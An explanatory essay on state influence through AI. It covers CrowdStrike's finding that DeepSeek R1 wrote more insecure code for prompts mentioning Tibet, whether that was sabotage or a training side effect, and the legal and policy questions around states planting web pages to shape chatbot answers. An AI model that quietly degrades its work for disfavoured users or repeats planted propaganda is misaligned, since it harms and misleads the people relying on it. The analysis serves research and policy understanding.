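In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Of the programs written for those requests, 27.2% had such flaws, compared with 19% when the request contained no politically sensitive words. CrowdStrike had downloaded the model, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

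CrowdStrike did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, even though the result looks like sabotage of people the Chinese government dislikes. A government that wanted to sabotage them might well choose a method this hard to notice, but CrowdStrike suggested that the insecure code was a side effect. Training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and this may have made its work on unrelated tasks worse. Other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it behave badly elsewhere.

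DeepSeek's training records could show which explanation is right, whereas repeating the experiment with more prompts would only make the 27.2% figure more precise. If the records showed that staff had paired requests mentioning Tibet with examples of insecure code, sabotage would be hard to deny. If they showed that the flaws appeared after political training that contained no code, an unintended side effect would be much more likely. Without the records, CrowdStrike's result is evidence of a danger to users but weak evidence that anyone intended the flaws.

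### What the law requires

None of the main legal rules requires proof of all five claims, and most can apply without proof of intent.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on state responsibility | A state's officials did it, or the state instructed, directed or controlled those who did, and it broke an international obligation | Not for attribution; otherwise it depends on the obligation |
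| EU sanctions for Russian destabilisation | A link to information manipulation that is attributable to the Russian government and threatens democracy or security | Not expressly |
| US foreign-agent registration | Work for a foreign client that the agent believes will, or intends to, influence American policy or opinion | No, belief is enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Use of manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it | Not for the distortion, if there is an effect |

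Attribution usually starts with the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, what officials do in their official role counts as the state's conduct. If Sofia Zakharova approved an operation as an employee of the presidential administration, her approval was an act of Russia. Under Article 8, what private people and firms do also counts as the state's conduct if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

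Under Article 8, funding a group does not by itself make a state responsible for what the group does. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, would be responsible for the rebels' own violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court found no proof of such control. By that standard, proof that Moscow paid TigerWeb would not make Russia responsible for every page the firm published. The leaked chats about approvals at the Social Design Agency are much closer to the proof of control that the court required.

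Attributing the conduct to Russia would not by itself make Russia legally responsible, because the conduct must also break an international obligation. No general rule forbids a state from publishing lies abroad. The ban on intervening in another country's affairs applies only to coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether deceiving voters can count as coercion. A state could therefore admit to planting false claims in chatbots and still reasonably argue that it had not broken international law.

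EU sanctions are easier to impose. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) covers people and firms that are responsible for, support or benefit from information manipulation, as long as the underlying actions are "attributable to" the Russian government. It does not require proof that anyone wanted to influence an AI model, or that any model's answers changed. It does not expressly require intent, but the EU normally describes information manipulation as intentional, so the term implies some purpose. Those listed can submit observations, and the EU's courts can annul a listing that lacks a solid factual basis.

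US registration depends on the relationship and the activity, not on whether the content is false. One trigger is political activity, which the law defines as anything the person "believes will, or that the person intends to" influence American policy or opinion. Piro answered yes to the question about political activities, which is useful evidence that Israel wanted an effect abroad, but the answer would be the same if every Hanover report were accurate. Criminal penalties for failing to register require a wilful violation, so intent matters when prosecutors pursue someone who didn't register.

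The AI Act's ban is the only one of the four written for AI, but it applies to those who sell, supply or use an AI system. A contractor who fills two hundred websites with the claim about Ostrelka does none of these just by publishing pages. But a Norvian developer that trained its chatbot to deceive foreign users could come under the ban. A regulator could then rely on the chatbot's effect instead of finding a memo about its objective.

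Intent still matters in part, though, because the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, the company need not have intended significant harm, and an intention to distort behaviour should not be presumed when the cause is an outside factor beyond the company's control. A developer whose chatbot picked up a planted page might use the second point as a defence. In any case, a wrong answer about a village would rarely lead a user to make a decision likely to cause significant harm.

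### Should policy wait for proof of intent?

The argument for acting early is that proof may come too late. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO governments, told Laine and colleagues that the Social Design Agency's work could take years to have visible effects, and that an effective response might be impossible by then. Euronews' *Репортёры без границ* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders wants chatbots regulated like media platforms because they carry Russian propaganda, a reason that doesn't depend on proving who planted it.

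Accidental influence misleads users just as badly as deliberate influence. If Waight and her colleagues are right that state media's past influence on models was unintended, a policy that requires proof of intent would never address it.

The opposite view is that governments will regulate on bad evidence. flyingpenguin makes this argument against the Demos study, which it says accused Russia of rigging websites for AI without testing more ordinary explanations. It also points out that the study's funder helped design Britain's law on online platforms and so had an interest in extending it. The objection about untested explanations is fair, but a funder's motives do not make a result wrong. A vague offence of manipulating AI could also catch campaigners and businesses that only want chatbots to describe them accurately.

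Exaggerated accusations can also help the accused. Rid argues that alarmed Western coverage gave the Social Design Agency its biggest successes, because the agency could show the coverage to the Kremlin and ask for more money. But he thinks too little exposure helps propagandists too, so he prefers sober, accurate reports combined with measures that take away their equipment. The EU's new listing of the agency makes such measures easier because, as Martin notes, the rules behind it allow bans on transactions involving servers and network equipment.

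Much of the disagreement disappears if each measure is considered separately. A developer can correct a false answer, label a state source or find a better one without knowing why a page exists. GDI takes this view of citations, which it thinks need not be a problem if the chatbot identifies the source and gives the necessary context. Freezing someone's bank account or accusing a foreign government of deception should require stronger evidence of intent, because a mistake could punish an innocent person or start a diplomatic dispute over a coincidence.

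GDI's other proposal is a changing list of hostile states' websites for chatbots to exclude. Listing a site would require evidence that a state is behind it, but not that the state wanted to influence AI. Somebody would also have to decide which states are hostile. The Hanover Institute is openly state-funded and was very probably built for chatbots, but a list drawn up in Washington would almost certainly leave it out.
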